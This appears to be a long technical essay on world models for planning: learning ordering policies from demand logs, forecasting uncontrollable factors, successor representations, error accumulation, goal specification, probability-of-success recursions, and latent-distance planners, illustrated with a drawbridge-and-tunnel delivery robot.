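A shop can use a record of past demand to work out how any ordering policy would have performed, even one it has never tried. Suppose customers want 3 units on Monday, 5 on Tuesday and 2 on Wednesday. A shop that refills its shelf to 4 units every morning sells 3, 4 and 2, or 9 in total, and stores a total of 3 unsold units over the three nights. A shop that refills to 6 sells all 10 but stores 8. If each sale earns £1 and storing a unit overnight costs 10p, the first policy makes £8.70 and the second makes £9.20.

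Maggiar and colleagues use such records to train a neural network that chooses the orders. The formula for the stock level is known and differentiable almost everywhere, so they can calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the total profit, and adjust the weights to increase it. They train one network on many products, with a single demand history for each, because a real company has only one history per product. The network matched or beat established methods on several classic inventory problems, with little tuning.

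The demand record must show what customers wanted, not just what they bought. A shop that sells out of 4 units records 4 sales even if a fifth customer left with nothing, so its sales figures depend on how much stock it ordered. Demand may also stop being uncontrollable if empty shelves drive customers away for good, or if the shop sets its own prices.

The network chooses an order directly from past demand, without having to produce a forecast. The traditional method forecasts demand as accurately as possible, then calculates the best order from the forecast. Maggiar and colleagues found that choosing the order directly worked better in a test on realistic demand that changed over time. This is probably because a forecaster trained for accuracy treats all errors alike, whereas running out of stock may cost the shop far more than having a unit left over. Liang and colleagues' guarantee covers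 an algorithm that does forecast first, but it assumes a limited number of demand levels whose transition probabilities stay the same from one trip to the next.

So an agent may need to observe something uncontrollable without needing to predict it separately. Maggiar and colleagues cite successful experiments at Amazon with the kind of system they describe, and an implementation at the Chinese retailer JD.com.

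### Rolling the uncontrollable part forward

In other tasks, an explicit forecast helps. For example, a driver who waits until another car is in the way will brake too late. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) first forecasts the uncontrollable part, then uses that forecast to choose an action.

Iso-Dream's world model has one branch that takes the agent's actions as input, one that doesn't, and one for scenery that doesn't change. The branch without actions can predict several steps ahead before the agent has decided what to do. The system compares the current controllable state with each predicted uncontrollable state and gives the closest matches the most weight. It then adds the weighted average of the predictions to the controllable state, and the policy uses the result to choose an action.

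In principle, the forecast gives the policy no new information, since the system calculates it from the present uncontrollable state. On the river, knowing that the bridge is down now is enough to choose the best route. But a policy network given only the present state has to learn what that state implies about the future. Supplying the forecast probably makes that learning easier, especially when there are many moving objects.

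Pan and colleagues tested the 2023 version, Iso-Dream++, in the driving simulator CARLA, on a highway with 30 other vehicles. The score rewarded progress along the road and penalised collisions and steering. After 500,000 steps of experience, Iso-Dream++ averaged about 60, compared with 25 for Denoised MDPs and 10 for DreamerV2. These systems are several years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

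Comparing versions of the same system gives better evidence that forecasting helped. Iso-Dream++ did significantly worse when its policy received no predictions of the other vehicles. Looking 5 steps ahead worked best, but looking 10 or 15 steps ahead made little difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that errors in the longer predictions may have offset their benefits.

A forecast is useful only if the branches have divided the world correctly. In the 2022 version, the branch that receives actions sometimes learned to predict everything, leaving almost nothing for the other. Iso-Dream++ discourages this by testing each branch with different made-up actions from the same state. Training favours predictions that change with the action in the branch for controllable things and predictions that stay the same in the other.

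For movement tasks with a video playing in the background, Pan and colleagues used the uncontrollable branch only while training the world model and then discarded it. The video affected neither the body's movement nor the reward, so the policy did not need a forecast of it. On the walking task, Iso-Dream scored 911 and DreamerV2 scored 655.

Iso-Dream learns which things move independently of its actions but not whether they matter, so a person has to turn its forecasts on for traffic and off for background videos, as the researchers did. Pan and colleagues list this reliance on prior knowledge as a limitation. A single on/off setting would not be enough for the robot on the riverbank, because it needs a forecast of the drawbridge but not of the screen, and both belong to the same branch.

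## Representing predicted futures

A robot can store its forecast of the drawbridge in several forms, and the form determines which questions the planner can answer with it. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predictive models from predictive representations. An agent can run a model forward to answer almost any question about the future, given enough computing time. A representation stores the answers to certain questions in advance, which makes it faster but less flexible.

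For a bridge that is down now, the main forms look like this:

| Form | Forecast | What a planner can ask |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted state | 0.8 of the way down | What is the average outcome? |
| Distribution over next states | Down 0.8, up 0.2 | How likely is each outcome of the next step? |
| Sampled rollouts | About 88 of 100 imagined bridge trips succeed | How often does a given sequence of events happen? |
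| Successor representation | 1.5 discounted steps down, 0.5 up | How much reward will one policy collect, for any reward? |
| Value estimate | 0.88 for the bridge, 0.75 for the tunnel | Which action is best for the present goal? |

### Why one predicted state misleads

The simplest world model outputs a single next state, and its designers usually train it to minimise squared error. For example, a model might represent a lowered bridge as 1 and a raised one as 0. If the bridge is down two thirds of the time and the robot hasn't seen it recently, predicting 1 gives an average squared error of 0.333, while predicting 2/3 gives 0.222, the lowest possible. Training therefore favours predicting a bridge that is two-thirds down, a state the bridge is never in. Moerland and colleagues explain that, in general, a network trained this way learns the mean of the possible next states, even when that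 mean falls between the states that actually occur.

If the planner treats this prediction as a real state, it has to work out what happens when a robot tries to cross a bridge that is two-thirds down, and no log contains such a case. Rounding the prediction doesn't help much. If the bridge is down now, the mean for the next step is 0.8, which rounds to "down", so the planner treats the crossing as certain. It would then choose the bridge route, which succeeds only 88% of the time, instead of a tunnel that was clear 95% of the time.

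### Distributions and rollouts

A distribution over next states avoids this mistake because it represents the two outcomes separately. But a separate distribution for each future step isn't enough, because it leaves out how the steps depend on each other. Suppose a bridge that is down now will be down at step 1 with probability 0.8 and at step 2 with probability 0.72, and the robot gets across if the bridge is down at either step. Treating the steps as independent gives the robot a 1 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.944 chance of crossing, but the true figure is 0.88, because a bridge that is up at step 1 tends to stay up. The planner has to consider whole sequences of states, using the probability of each state given the one before.

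The number of possible sequences soon becomes too large to list, so planners sample rollouts instead. Moerland and colleagues note that complete distributions are practical mostly in small state spaces. In larger ones, researchers use generative networks that can only draw samples. With 100 rollouts, the robot's estimate of the bridge route's success has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many rollouts.

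### The successor representation

The *successor representation* is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s̃) = expected value of the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × (1 if the state at step t + 1 is s̃, otherwise 0)

Here s is the present state, γ is the discount factor, and the agent follows a fixed policy. With γ = 0.5, the table for the drawbridge is:

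| Bridge now | Discounted steps down | Discounted steps up |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent can compute the value of any set of rewards by multiplying each entry by the reward in that state and adding the results. If the port collects a toll of 2 for every step the bridge is up, its expected discounted income is 0.5 × 2 = 1 when the bridge starts down and 2 when it starts up. If the port doubles the toll, the robot can double both values without learning anything new.

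The agent can learn the table without estimating transition probabilities. After each step from s to s′, it moves M(s, s̃) part of the way towards a target:

target = (1 if s′ is s̃, otherwise 0) + γM(s′, s̃)

Carvalho and colleagues point out that the table adapts easily to new rewards but not to new dynamics. If a lowered bridge now stays down only half the time, all four entries change. Even the expected time down for a bridge that starts raised falls from 1.0 to 0.84, although a raised bridge behaves as before.

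The table also depends on the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a maze in which the entry for a square on the way to the goal is 0.16 under random movement and 0.66 under the best policy. But the drawbridge's table is the same for every policy because the robot can't affect the bridge, so the robot needs to learn it only once.

The entries don't record the order of events, so the robot can't calculate the 0.88 from them. A table that also included the robot's position and the time could provide that figure, but only for the policy it described.

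For large or continuous worlds, researchers use a *successor model*, which multiplies the entries by 1 − γ to make them probabilities. For a lowered bridge, they become 0.75 and 0.25. These are the chances of finding the bridge down or up when the process stops, if it has a 1 − γ chance of stopping after each step. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) train a network to sample from this distribution, so it can generate a distant state without predicting every step in between. On long tasks, planning over sequences of ready-made policies with this model led to a 200% relative improvement over planning single actions with a one-step model. The two methods differ in both the model and the options the planner chooses between, so the gain can't be attributed to the predictions alone.

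A *value estimate* stores even less. Knowing that the bridge is worth 0.88 and the tunnel 0.75 is enough to choose between them. But if the deadline moves to step 2, the correct values become 0.8 and 0, which the robot can't work out from the old ones.

### Pixels, rewards or latent features

A learned model has limited capacity, and its training objective determines what it keeps. The *Dreamer* systems learn latent states from which they can redraw the camera image. They then train a policy on rollouts of those states. Leaving out weights and smaller terms, their world model minimises

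image error + reward error + KL

where KL, as in Denoised MDPs, penalises latent states that the model failed to predict. Because these latent states are random, the model can represent a lowered bridge and a raised one as separate possibilities. Zidan and colleagues describe how the series grew from simple control tasks to many domains with one algorithm. Like an autoencoder, a Dreamer model can neglect small but important details. A warning lamp on the bridge might cover 20 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so the model would lose little by leaving it out.

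*MuZero*, from DeepMind, doesn't redraw anything. It imagines several steps ahead and learns to predict only what its search needs:

sum over imagined steps of (reward error + value error + policy error)

The policy error compares the predicted action probabilities with those from the search. Zidan and colleagues note that MuZero achieved superhuman performance in several domains without being given their rules. On the river, this objective would favour keeping the drawbridge and dropping the screen, without an inverse model. However, a model trained only for deliveries may retain nothing about the boats, so it would be little use if the owner later wanted photographs of them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes such models as useful insofar as they preserve reward, value, reachability and the causal structure relevant to actions.

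Joint-embedding models predict their own latent features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, analyse this version of the loss:

‖g(f(x), a) − f(x⁺)‖² + (g(f(x), a) · f(x′))²

Here f is the encoder, and the predictor g estimates the latent state of the next image, x⁺. The second term makes predictions differ from the latent state of an unrelated image, x′, which discourages latent collapse.

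This objective favours features that are easy to predict, which helps with a flickering screen but could harm the robot's forecast of the bridge. If one latent feature recorded the bridge as 0 or 1, even the best prediction would have an average squared error of 0.187. Dropping the bridge would remove that error, so only the second term, or some other part of the training, pushes the encoder to keep it.

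Cui and colleagues compared latent prediction with prediction of the full observation in a simulated world where a point moved across a plane. They added random features unrelated to the task. Both methods did about equally well on short, easy tasks, but the performance of latent prediction fell much less with more noise and more planning steps. The experiment shows the benefit of ignoring irrelevant randomness, but it doesn't test randomness that affects the task, like the drawbridge's.

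Their theory also describes a trade-off in the size of the latent state. A larger state can preserve more information about how actions change the world, but it takes more data to learn accurately. The extreme case is a state large enough to predict every detail of the observation.

### How errors accumulate

A planner that feeds predictions back into a one-step model also feeds back their errors. Suppose each prediction adds a new error ε, and an existing error is multiplied by L at every step. After T steps, the total is

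ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

If the robot's model misjudges its position by 1 cm per step, always in the same direction, the error after 20 steps is 20 cm, because L is 1. The error would be 57 cm if L were 1.1 and 8.8 cm if L were 0.9.

The bridge forecast behaves differently from the position forecast because the bridge's present state matters less the further ahead the model predicts. L is 0.4 for the bridge's probabilities. If the model wrongly gives a lowered bridge a 0.85 chance of staying down, its forecast for a bridge that is down now is off by 0.05 after one step. As the rollout gets longer, the error peaks at about 0.064 and then settles at 0.061.

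Cui and colleagues prove a bound for planning with a joint-embedding model. Their measure of regret is the gap between the best possible probability of reaching the goal image and the probability the plan achieves. Over T steps,

average regret ≤ 2Tc√R

where R is a measure of the training error and c depends on how common different images are. With c = 1 and R = 0.0001, the bound is 0.02 for one step and 0.2 for ten. At 50 steps it reaches 1, which guarantees nothing.

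The bound grows in proportion to T, as the position error does when L = 1. It assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover the drawbridge. Linear growth may also be too optimistic, because the proof applies a one-step result at every step. That result is for an action chosen to reach the next state, but an agent making a longer plan chooses its actions to reach the final state. In one of Cui and colleagues' block-pushing experiments, the success rate fell from 64% at a horizon of 25 to 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75, although longer tasks are also harder for other reasons.

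Moerland and colleagues describe two remedies. Designers can train a one-step model on the errors of whole rollouts, or train a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead so that no prediction becomes an input. Either way, they need to measure errors at the prediction horizons the planner will use. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) does this by giving every model the same history and future actions, measuring the squared latent error at each step, and summing the errors over the rollout.

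Accumulating error isn't always the main limit on planning. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested models on simulated robot-arm tasks by comparing an expert's next actions with 100 random action sequences. They counted a model as reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. With five-step rollouts, the models were reliable only for targets five to ten steps away, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Training one model on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended its range from five steps to ten, but longer rollouts in training gave no further gain.

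They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors. With five-step rollouts, success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps ahead to 20. The learned model achieved 40% at the longer distance. No five-step plan could reach a target 20 steps ahead, and closeness to the target was a poor guide to progress, since a robot arm may have to move away from an object before it can grasp it.

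For distant goals, planning purely in imagination with short rollouts succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning after new observations raised this to 30%, and using rollouts long enough to reach the goal raised it to 47%. In this case, the benefit of longer rollouts outweighed their extra error. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) likewise found that a latent model could predict well but still be poor for planning. Choosing models by their prediction loss favoured ones whose latent distances were less useful for planning.

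### Predicting events instead of steps

Much of the time, nothing relevant to a plan changes, so *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) predicts events and the delays before them. A robot that has switched on a kettle needs to know that the water will boil later, but not its temperature at every moment, and it can chop vegetables in the meantime.

Their model consists of *causal processes*. Each has conditions that start it, conditions that must stay true while it runs, an effect, a weight for how likely the effect is, and a probability distribution over the delay. In one learned process, a jug under a running tap becomes full after an average of about 33 time steps, provided the tap stays on and the jug stays under it.

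Liang, Nguyen and colleagues call this process exogenous because it continues without further action, even if the robot started it. Under Dietterich and colleagues' definition, the water in the jug would be controllable, because the robot's actions affect whether it rises. The drawbridge is exogenous under both definitions.

The planner searches over sequences of the robot's actions and jumps from one event to the next. Waiting is also an action, and it ends when something relevant changes. On the river, "wait until the bridge moves" would be one step of a plan, however many clock ticks it took.

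ExoPredicator starts with the robot's basic skills, such as picking up and placing objects, some basic facts, and one or two demonstrations. It learns the outside processes as follows:

1. A language model proposes new yes-or-no facts, such as whether a jug is full, as short programs that can query a vision model.
2. The system cuts its recorded experience wherever a fact changes, and groups the clips in which the same facts changed.
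3. For each group, a language model suggests conditions that might have caused the change. The system chooses among them by how well they explain the data, with a preference for simpler explanations.
4. It estimates the delays and weights, makes a plan, tries it, and revises the model with the new experience.

In five simulated tabletop environments, ExoPredicator solved between 92.7% and 99.3% of test tasks, which had more objects and more complex goals than the training tasks. A version that learned nothing solved none in four environments and 62% in the fifth, where recognising an impossible domino puzzle counted as solving it. A version with handwritten processes that all had the same delay also solved almost no tasks, which suggests that timing was essential.

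The system still missed some causes. In the water-boiling environment, it learned that water spills when there is no jug under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is full. The experiments also gave the system object tracking and working motor skills, which a real robot might lack. The delay distributions are bell-shaped, which suits a jug with a typical filling time. They suit the drawbridge less well, because it has the same chance of rising at every step, however long it has been down.

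### Uncertainty and calibration

The robot can be uncertain about the bridge in two ways. After 50 observations of a lowered bridge, the robot's estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.057. With 5,000 observations, the error would be about 0.006. More data reduces this *epistemic* uncertainty. But even if the robot knew the probability exactly, it would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty about what a lowered bridge will do next, because the bridge's behavior is random (*aleatoric* uncertainty).

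What counts as random depends on what the robot observes. If it could see approaching boats, it might predict the bridge much better. Recording more steps that don't show the boats wouldn't help, but a better camera or a memory of earlier images might.

Designers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models on resampled versions of the same data and measuring how much the models disagree. If the robot has tried the tunnel four times and found it clear three times, the models' estimates of the chance that it is clear would have a standard deviation of about 0.22. After 5,000 observations of the lowered bridge, nearly all the models would put its chance of staying down close to 0.8, even though its next move would still be random.

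For a single delivery, a tunnel with a known success rate of 0.75 is as good as one with an uncertain success rate that the robot estimates at 0.75 on average. Only the uncertain tunnel is worth exploring to inform later trips.

A model is *calibrated* if the events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. To check this, designers group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare each group with what happened. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.8 that the bridge would stay down in each of 1,000 forecasts. If the bridge stayed down 790 times, the difference could easily be chance, but 700 would show that the forecasts were too high. Designers should repeat the check for each number of steps ahead, since a model may be calibrated for one step but not for ten.

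Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A model that always gave the bridge a 2/3 chance of being down would be calibrated over many trips, but the robot couldn't use it to decide when to take the tunnel. This weakness shows up in the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, which is 0.222 for the constant forecast and 0.187 for one that uses the bridge's present position.

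Designers also need to check the forecasts for plans the robot actually chooses, because a planner tends to select plans that the model's errors make look better than they are. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) compares the progress predicted for each chosen plan with the progress the agent makes. On 100 new goals for a simulated walking robot, the robot made 22% of the progress the original planner had predicted on average. With MotionPort, the paper's own method, it made 69%, so the forecasts were still too optimistic, but much less so.

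## Stating a goal and planning for its probability

A forecast doesn't tell the robot what to aim for. Its designers could state the goal of the delivery in several ways:

| Form of goal | For the delivery |
|---|---|
| Set of states | Every state in which the parcel reached the far bank by step 3 |
| Goal image | A photograph of the parcel on the far bank |
| Reward or utility function | 1 for a parcel on time, −2 for a stranded robot, 0 for any other failure |
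| Goal-model | A model of the delivery as it should be, including how its parts fit together |

A goal can be a set of states that count as success, and it can leave most of the scene unspecified. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a function picks out the coordinates that matter, such as an object's position, and the agent succeeds if they fall within a goal region. A goal image is easier to supply, but it also includes irrelevant details, such as an advertisement on a screen.

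A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it can express that one failure is worse than another. It can also express a goal defined as a set of states. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) assigns a reward of 1 to the goal states and 0 to all others, and ends the process at the goal so that the agent can't collect the reward twice. The largest expected reward then equals the largest probability of reaching the goal.

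### Goal-models and gambles

In *On Goal-Models*, published in February 2026, Richard Ngo argues that goal-models describe the goals of intelligent agents better than utility functions do. He calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they can score any possible world, but the usual examples depend on simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. He calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect's idea of a great cathedral includes how each part fits with the others, but may not give a meaningful score to a very different cathedral.

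An agent can use such a model to guide its actions without scoring anything. Ngo compares the agent to a rocket that keeps checking and correcting its course, without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be. He describes the idea as unfinished, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

A goal-model may not be enough to choose between gambles. Suppose the bridge is up, and the tunnel drips, so any parcel that goes through it arrives damp. The robot's goal-model describes a dry parcel on the far bank. The bridge gives a 64% chance of a dry parcel, and the tunnel gives a 75% chance of a damp one. A complete ranking of dry above damp above undelivered still doesn't settle which route is better, but a utility function does. If a dry parcel is worth 1 and an undelivered one 0, the tunnel is better when a damp parcel is worth more than 0.64 / 0.75, or about 0.85.

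Ngo suggests that this can be the wrong question, since great artists and architects are great partly because they won't compromise. But the robot has to take one of the two gambles, or stay where it is and certainly fail. Ngo also accepts that steering isn't enough when the goal is far away. For example, a school student who wants to run a major company first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. So an agent with a goal-model also seems to need probabilities, and a way to trade off outcomes that only partly match the goal.

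One commenter on the essay thinks a goal-model can sometimes supply a partial ranking of outcomes, at least in the domain where the agent acts. They also see an advantage in goal-models when an agent discovers that something its goal depends on doesn't exist: the agent may be able to repair the goal, because the model includes how the goal's parts relate to each other.

### The greatest probability of success

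In the ordinary delivery, where there are no drips and all failures are equally bad, the robot only needs to maximise the probability of success. Let W(c, u; h) be the greatest probability of reaching the goal with h steps left, where c is the robot's position and u is the state of the bridge. W is 1 once the parcel is across, and 0 if time runs out first.

Suppose the robot takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Its chance of success is the average of its best chances from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that state is. The robot can choose the action, so it takes the maximum over actions. It can't choose what the bridge does, so it has to average over that:

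W(c, u; h) = max over a of Σ P(u′ | u) × P(c′ | c, u, a) × W(c′, u′; h − 1)

The sum runs over all next values c′ and u′. The robot can solve this backwards from the deadline:

| Steps left | Robot's position | If the bridge is down | If the bridge is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the bridge | 1 (cross) | 0 |
| 2 | At the bridge | 1 (cross) | 0.4 (wait) |
| 3 | At the start | 0.88 (go to the bridge) | 0.75 (take the tunnel) |

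For the bottom row, the robot averages the values in the row above over the bridge's next position. This gives the bridge route the same 0.88 and 0.64 as before, which the robot compares with the tunnel's 0.75. Staying at the start for a step is worse in both cases, at 0.72 and 0.56. The calculation also produces the policy, because it records the best action in every situation.

The order of choosing and averaging matters. These are the chances of success when the bridge starts down, under different assumptions about what the robot can wait to find out:

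| Assumption | Chance of success by the best plan |
|---|---|
| The robot takes the bridge and fixes its one crossing in advance | 0.80 |
| The robot sees the bridge before each action | 0.88 |
| The robot knows the bridge's whole future before it sets off | 0.97 |
| The robot chooses how the bridge moves | 1 |

The 0.80 is for a plan that tries to cross as soon as the robot arrives and fails if the bridge is up. Reacting to the bridge therefore saves 80 parcels in every thousand. A fixed plan that repeats the crossing command would also reach 0.88, but only if a failed attempt does no harm and the robot ignores the command once it is across. *Planning with Uncertainty*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, makes the general point that an agent that can't predict exactly what will happen should plan how to react, not just fix a sequence of steps.

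The bottom row of the table comes from maximizing over the bridge's movements as well as the robot's. A planner makes this mistake if it treats a variable it cannot control as one of its own choices.

Without a deadline, h disappears and W appears on both sides of the equation. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, warn that the equation can then have several solutions. Suppose the tunnel is the only route and the robot can wait at the start indefinitely. Waiting leads back to the same state, so the equation for the start becomes W = max(W, 0.75), and any number from 0.75 to 1 satisfies it. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0.75. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes finding the smallest solution by giving every state except the goal a value of 0 and applying the equation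 repeatedly.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that after i rounds, each value is the greatest probability of reaching the goal within i steps. For a robot at a raised bridge, the values are 0, 0.4, 0.64, 0.784 and so on, approaching 1. With unlimited time, the bridge is therefore better than the tunnel.

### When the most probable plan is the wrong one

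The recursion treats all failures alike. Suppose that a robot which fails to cross the bridge is stranded, at a cost of 2, while staff can retrieve it from a blocked tunnel for free. A successful delivery is worth 1. If the bridge starts down, the routes are worth

bridge: 0.88 × 1 − 0.12 × 2 = 0.64

tunnel: 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The bridge is more likely to succeed but is the worse choice. This is true whenever being stranded costs more than about 1.08.

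The robot can use the same recursion with different final values. Being at a raised bridge with one step left is now worth −2 instead of 0, and with two steps left it is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8. If the bridge starts up, going to it is worth −0.08. The tunnel is the best route whether the bridge starts up or down, so the robot no longer needs to look at the bridge before choosing. Whether an uncontrollable variable is worth observing can therefore depend on the value assigned to failure.

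*Planning with Uncertainty* gives a more extreme example. An agent whose only goal was to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident would not get into a car, walk down a pavement or even go to the ground floor of a building. Planners that ignore failure have the opposite problem. *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2013) criticises conventional planners for maximising a plan's utility on the assumption that its actions succeed. Such a planner would send the robot to the bridge even when it was up, because that trip takes two steps instead of three.

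Kolobov and colleagues study how to plan when the agent can't be sure of avoiding *dead ends*, states from which it can't reach the goal. In one of their examples, someone with an expensive concert ticket can hire a business jet or take a cheaper flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight is the rational choice. In their other example, climbing Mount Everest, failure may mean death. If the penalty for failure is infinite, every plan has an infinite expected cost, since each has some chance of failing, and the agent can't use expected cost to compare them. Kolobov and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of success and use cost only to choose between plans that are equally likely to succeed.

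For a finite penalty D, they use this equation:

J(s) = min{D, min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]}

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s. The agent gives up and pays D if continuing would cost at least as much.

They prove that above some threshold for D, minimising expected cost gives the same plans as putting the probability of success first. For example, suppose either kind of failure costs the robot L, and the bridge route uses extra electricity worth 0.2. The bridge is then worth 0.68 − 0.12L and the tunnel 0.75 − 0.25L, so the bridge, which is more likely to succeed, is better only if L is more than about 0.54.

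Below the threshold, actions with very different risks can have the same expected cost. In an example from the paper, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3. Kolobov and colleagues don't know a principled way to choose D, but D = 500 gave the right policy on all 21 of their test problems. These were at least ten times faster to solve than the versions with an infinite penalty.

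The theorem assumes that all dead ends have the same penalty. For the stranded robot, raising the penalty for failure at the bridge from 2 to 500 makes the route more likely to reach the goal even less attractive. The designers have to decide how bad each kind of failure is, because this can't be calculated from probabilities.

*An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* uses a criterion that ranks reaching the goal above not reaching it but still lets a plan accept a slightly lower chance of success to reduce cost. The best policy under this criterion can depend on the agent's history as well as its present state, which makes planning harder.

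### Planning when there are too many states

The backward calculation needs a value for every state, which is impractical when the states are camera images. Many planners instead search for a good sequence of actions from the present state. A common algorithm is the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets out a version for reaching a goal image:

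1. Draw a number of action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict the final latent state for each sequence, and measure its squared distance from the latent state of the goal image.
3. Keep the sequences with the smallest distances.
4. Change the mean and spread of the distribution to match those sequences, and repeat.

The mean after the last round is the plan. Suppose the robot's goal is to stop 3 metres along the bank, and its first samples are drives of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 metres. If it keeps the best two, 2 and 4, the new distribution has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the next samples will mostly be close to the target.

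The robot doesn't have to carry out the whole plan. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the planner executes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. This method, called *model-predictive control*, lets the agent react to what it observes, but the planner still scores each sequence as if the agent would follow it to the end without replanning. Suppose the bridge is down, and the tunnel is clear with probability 0.85. A planner that considers only sequences with one crossing gives the bridge a 0.80 chance of success and chooses the tunnel. But a robot that went to the bridge and planned again there would get across with probability 0.88.

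*Goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning does more of the work in advance. The agent learns a policy that takes both the present state and a goal as inputs, as *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) describes. It can then pursue a new goal without a new search. To choose between actions, it can learn this value:

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the state at step t + 1 is g | s, a), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

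*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, with a suitable reward for reaching g, the value of an action equals this probability, which is the successor model's probability for the state g. *PRTS* (2026) uses the same result.

Q gives more weight to early arrivals, so it differs from the probability of ever reaching g. Suppose the bridge is up and the robot stays on the far bank after arriving. An arrival at step 2 contributes γ to Q, and an arrival at step 3 contributes γ². With γ = 0.5, the bridge scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.26 and the tunnel scores 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, so the robot would choose the bridge, even though the tunnel is more likely to get it to g. With γ = 0.9, the scores are 0.55 and 0.61, so it would choose the tunnel. In this example, γ must be above about 0.78 for the robot to choose the more probable route.

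The agent can learn to rank actions by Q without predicting images. In *contrastive* learning, a network receives a state and an action from the log and learns to distinguish a state that came later on the same trip from states chosen at random. After training, its score reflects how much more likely the goal is after this action than in general, which for a fixed goal ranks the actions in the same order as Q. The probabilities depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards, so they may be lower than they would be under the best policy. *Stabilizing Contrastive RL* (2023) uses camera images for both the states and the goals.

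### Distance to a goal image

Planners that use CEM with a latent world model often rely on the plain distance to the goal's latent state. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that nothing else affects how such a planner ranks the candidates.

Distance to the goal is a poor substitute for the probability of reaching it. With one step left, a robot beside a raised bridge looks close to the far bank in the camera image but has no chance of arriving in time. A robot in the tunnel isn't visible in the image, but it has a 0.75 chance of arriving in time.

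The distance also includes irrelevant details. *Learning Latent Goal Costs* describes a cost that averages over 256 patches of the image, with 1,280 numbers for each, and gives them all equal weight. Suppose the goal photograph includes a screen showing a shoe advertisement. If the model correctly predicts that the robot can't affect the screen, the advertisement adds the same amount to the cost of every plan of the same length, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But if the predicted screen varies slightly with the robot's actions, the planner will favour actions that seem to make the advertisement reappear.

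*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in LeWM, using the two-room task in which an agent has to go through a doorway. The agent succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away in the recorded data, but 27% of the time when it was 75 steps away. In every failed attempt examined, the agent got stuck in one region.

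To find out why, they placed the agent at positions throughout the two rooms and measured the latent distance to the goal from each. For one pair of start and goal positions, they compared these distances with the length of the shortest walkable path. The two measures ranked positions similarly within 12 pixels of the goal, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation over the whole map was −0.17. Some places far from the goal had lower latent distances than their surroundings, so a planner could get stuck there.

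The latent states did contain the agent's position. Methods that preserved only the relationships between neighbouring latent states recovered a good map of the rooms, while methods based on straight-line distances folded the map onto itself. You et al. therefore replaced the straight-line distance with the length of a path through stored training images, linking each image to others with similar latent states. This is like measuring the distance between two houses along the streets instead of in a straight line. The change raised the success rate for the farthest goals from 27% to 95%.

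Better predictions would not have fixed the problem with the original straight-line distance. When You and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, planning with this distance still succeeded only 19% of the time for the farthest goals. Testing four times as many candidate sequences raised the success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of the four tasks.

The path distance has limits too. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, it achieved only 36% for the farthest goals even with perfect predictions. One likely reason is that a gripper almost touching an object looks much like one holding it. The links also work in both directions, whereas the delivery robot can enter the tunnel but not turn back. And on the river, a path could include the bridge coming down as if that were a step the robot could take, so a path's length doesn't measure the probability of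 completing it.

### When more search makes plans worse

A planner that compares many plans can also overestimate the chance of success of the one it picks. Suppose the robot compares 10 plans that each have a 0.5 chance of success, and its model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated chance of about 0.65 on average. With 100 plans, this rises to about 0.75, although the plans are no better. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds.

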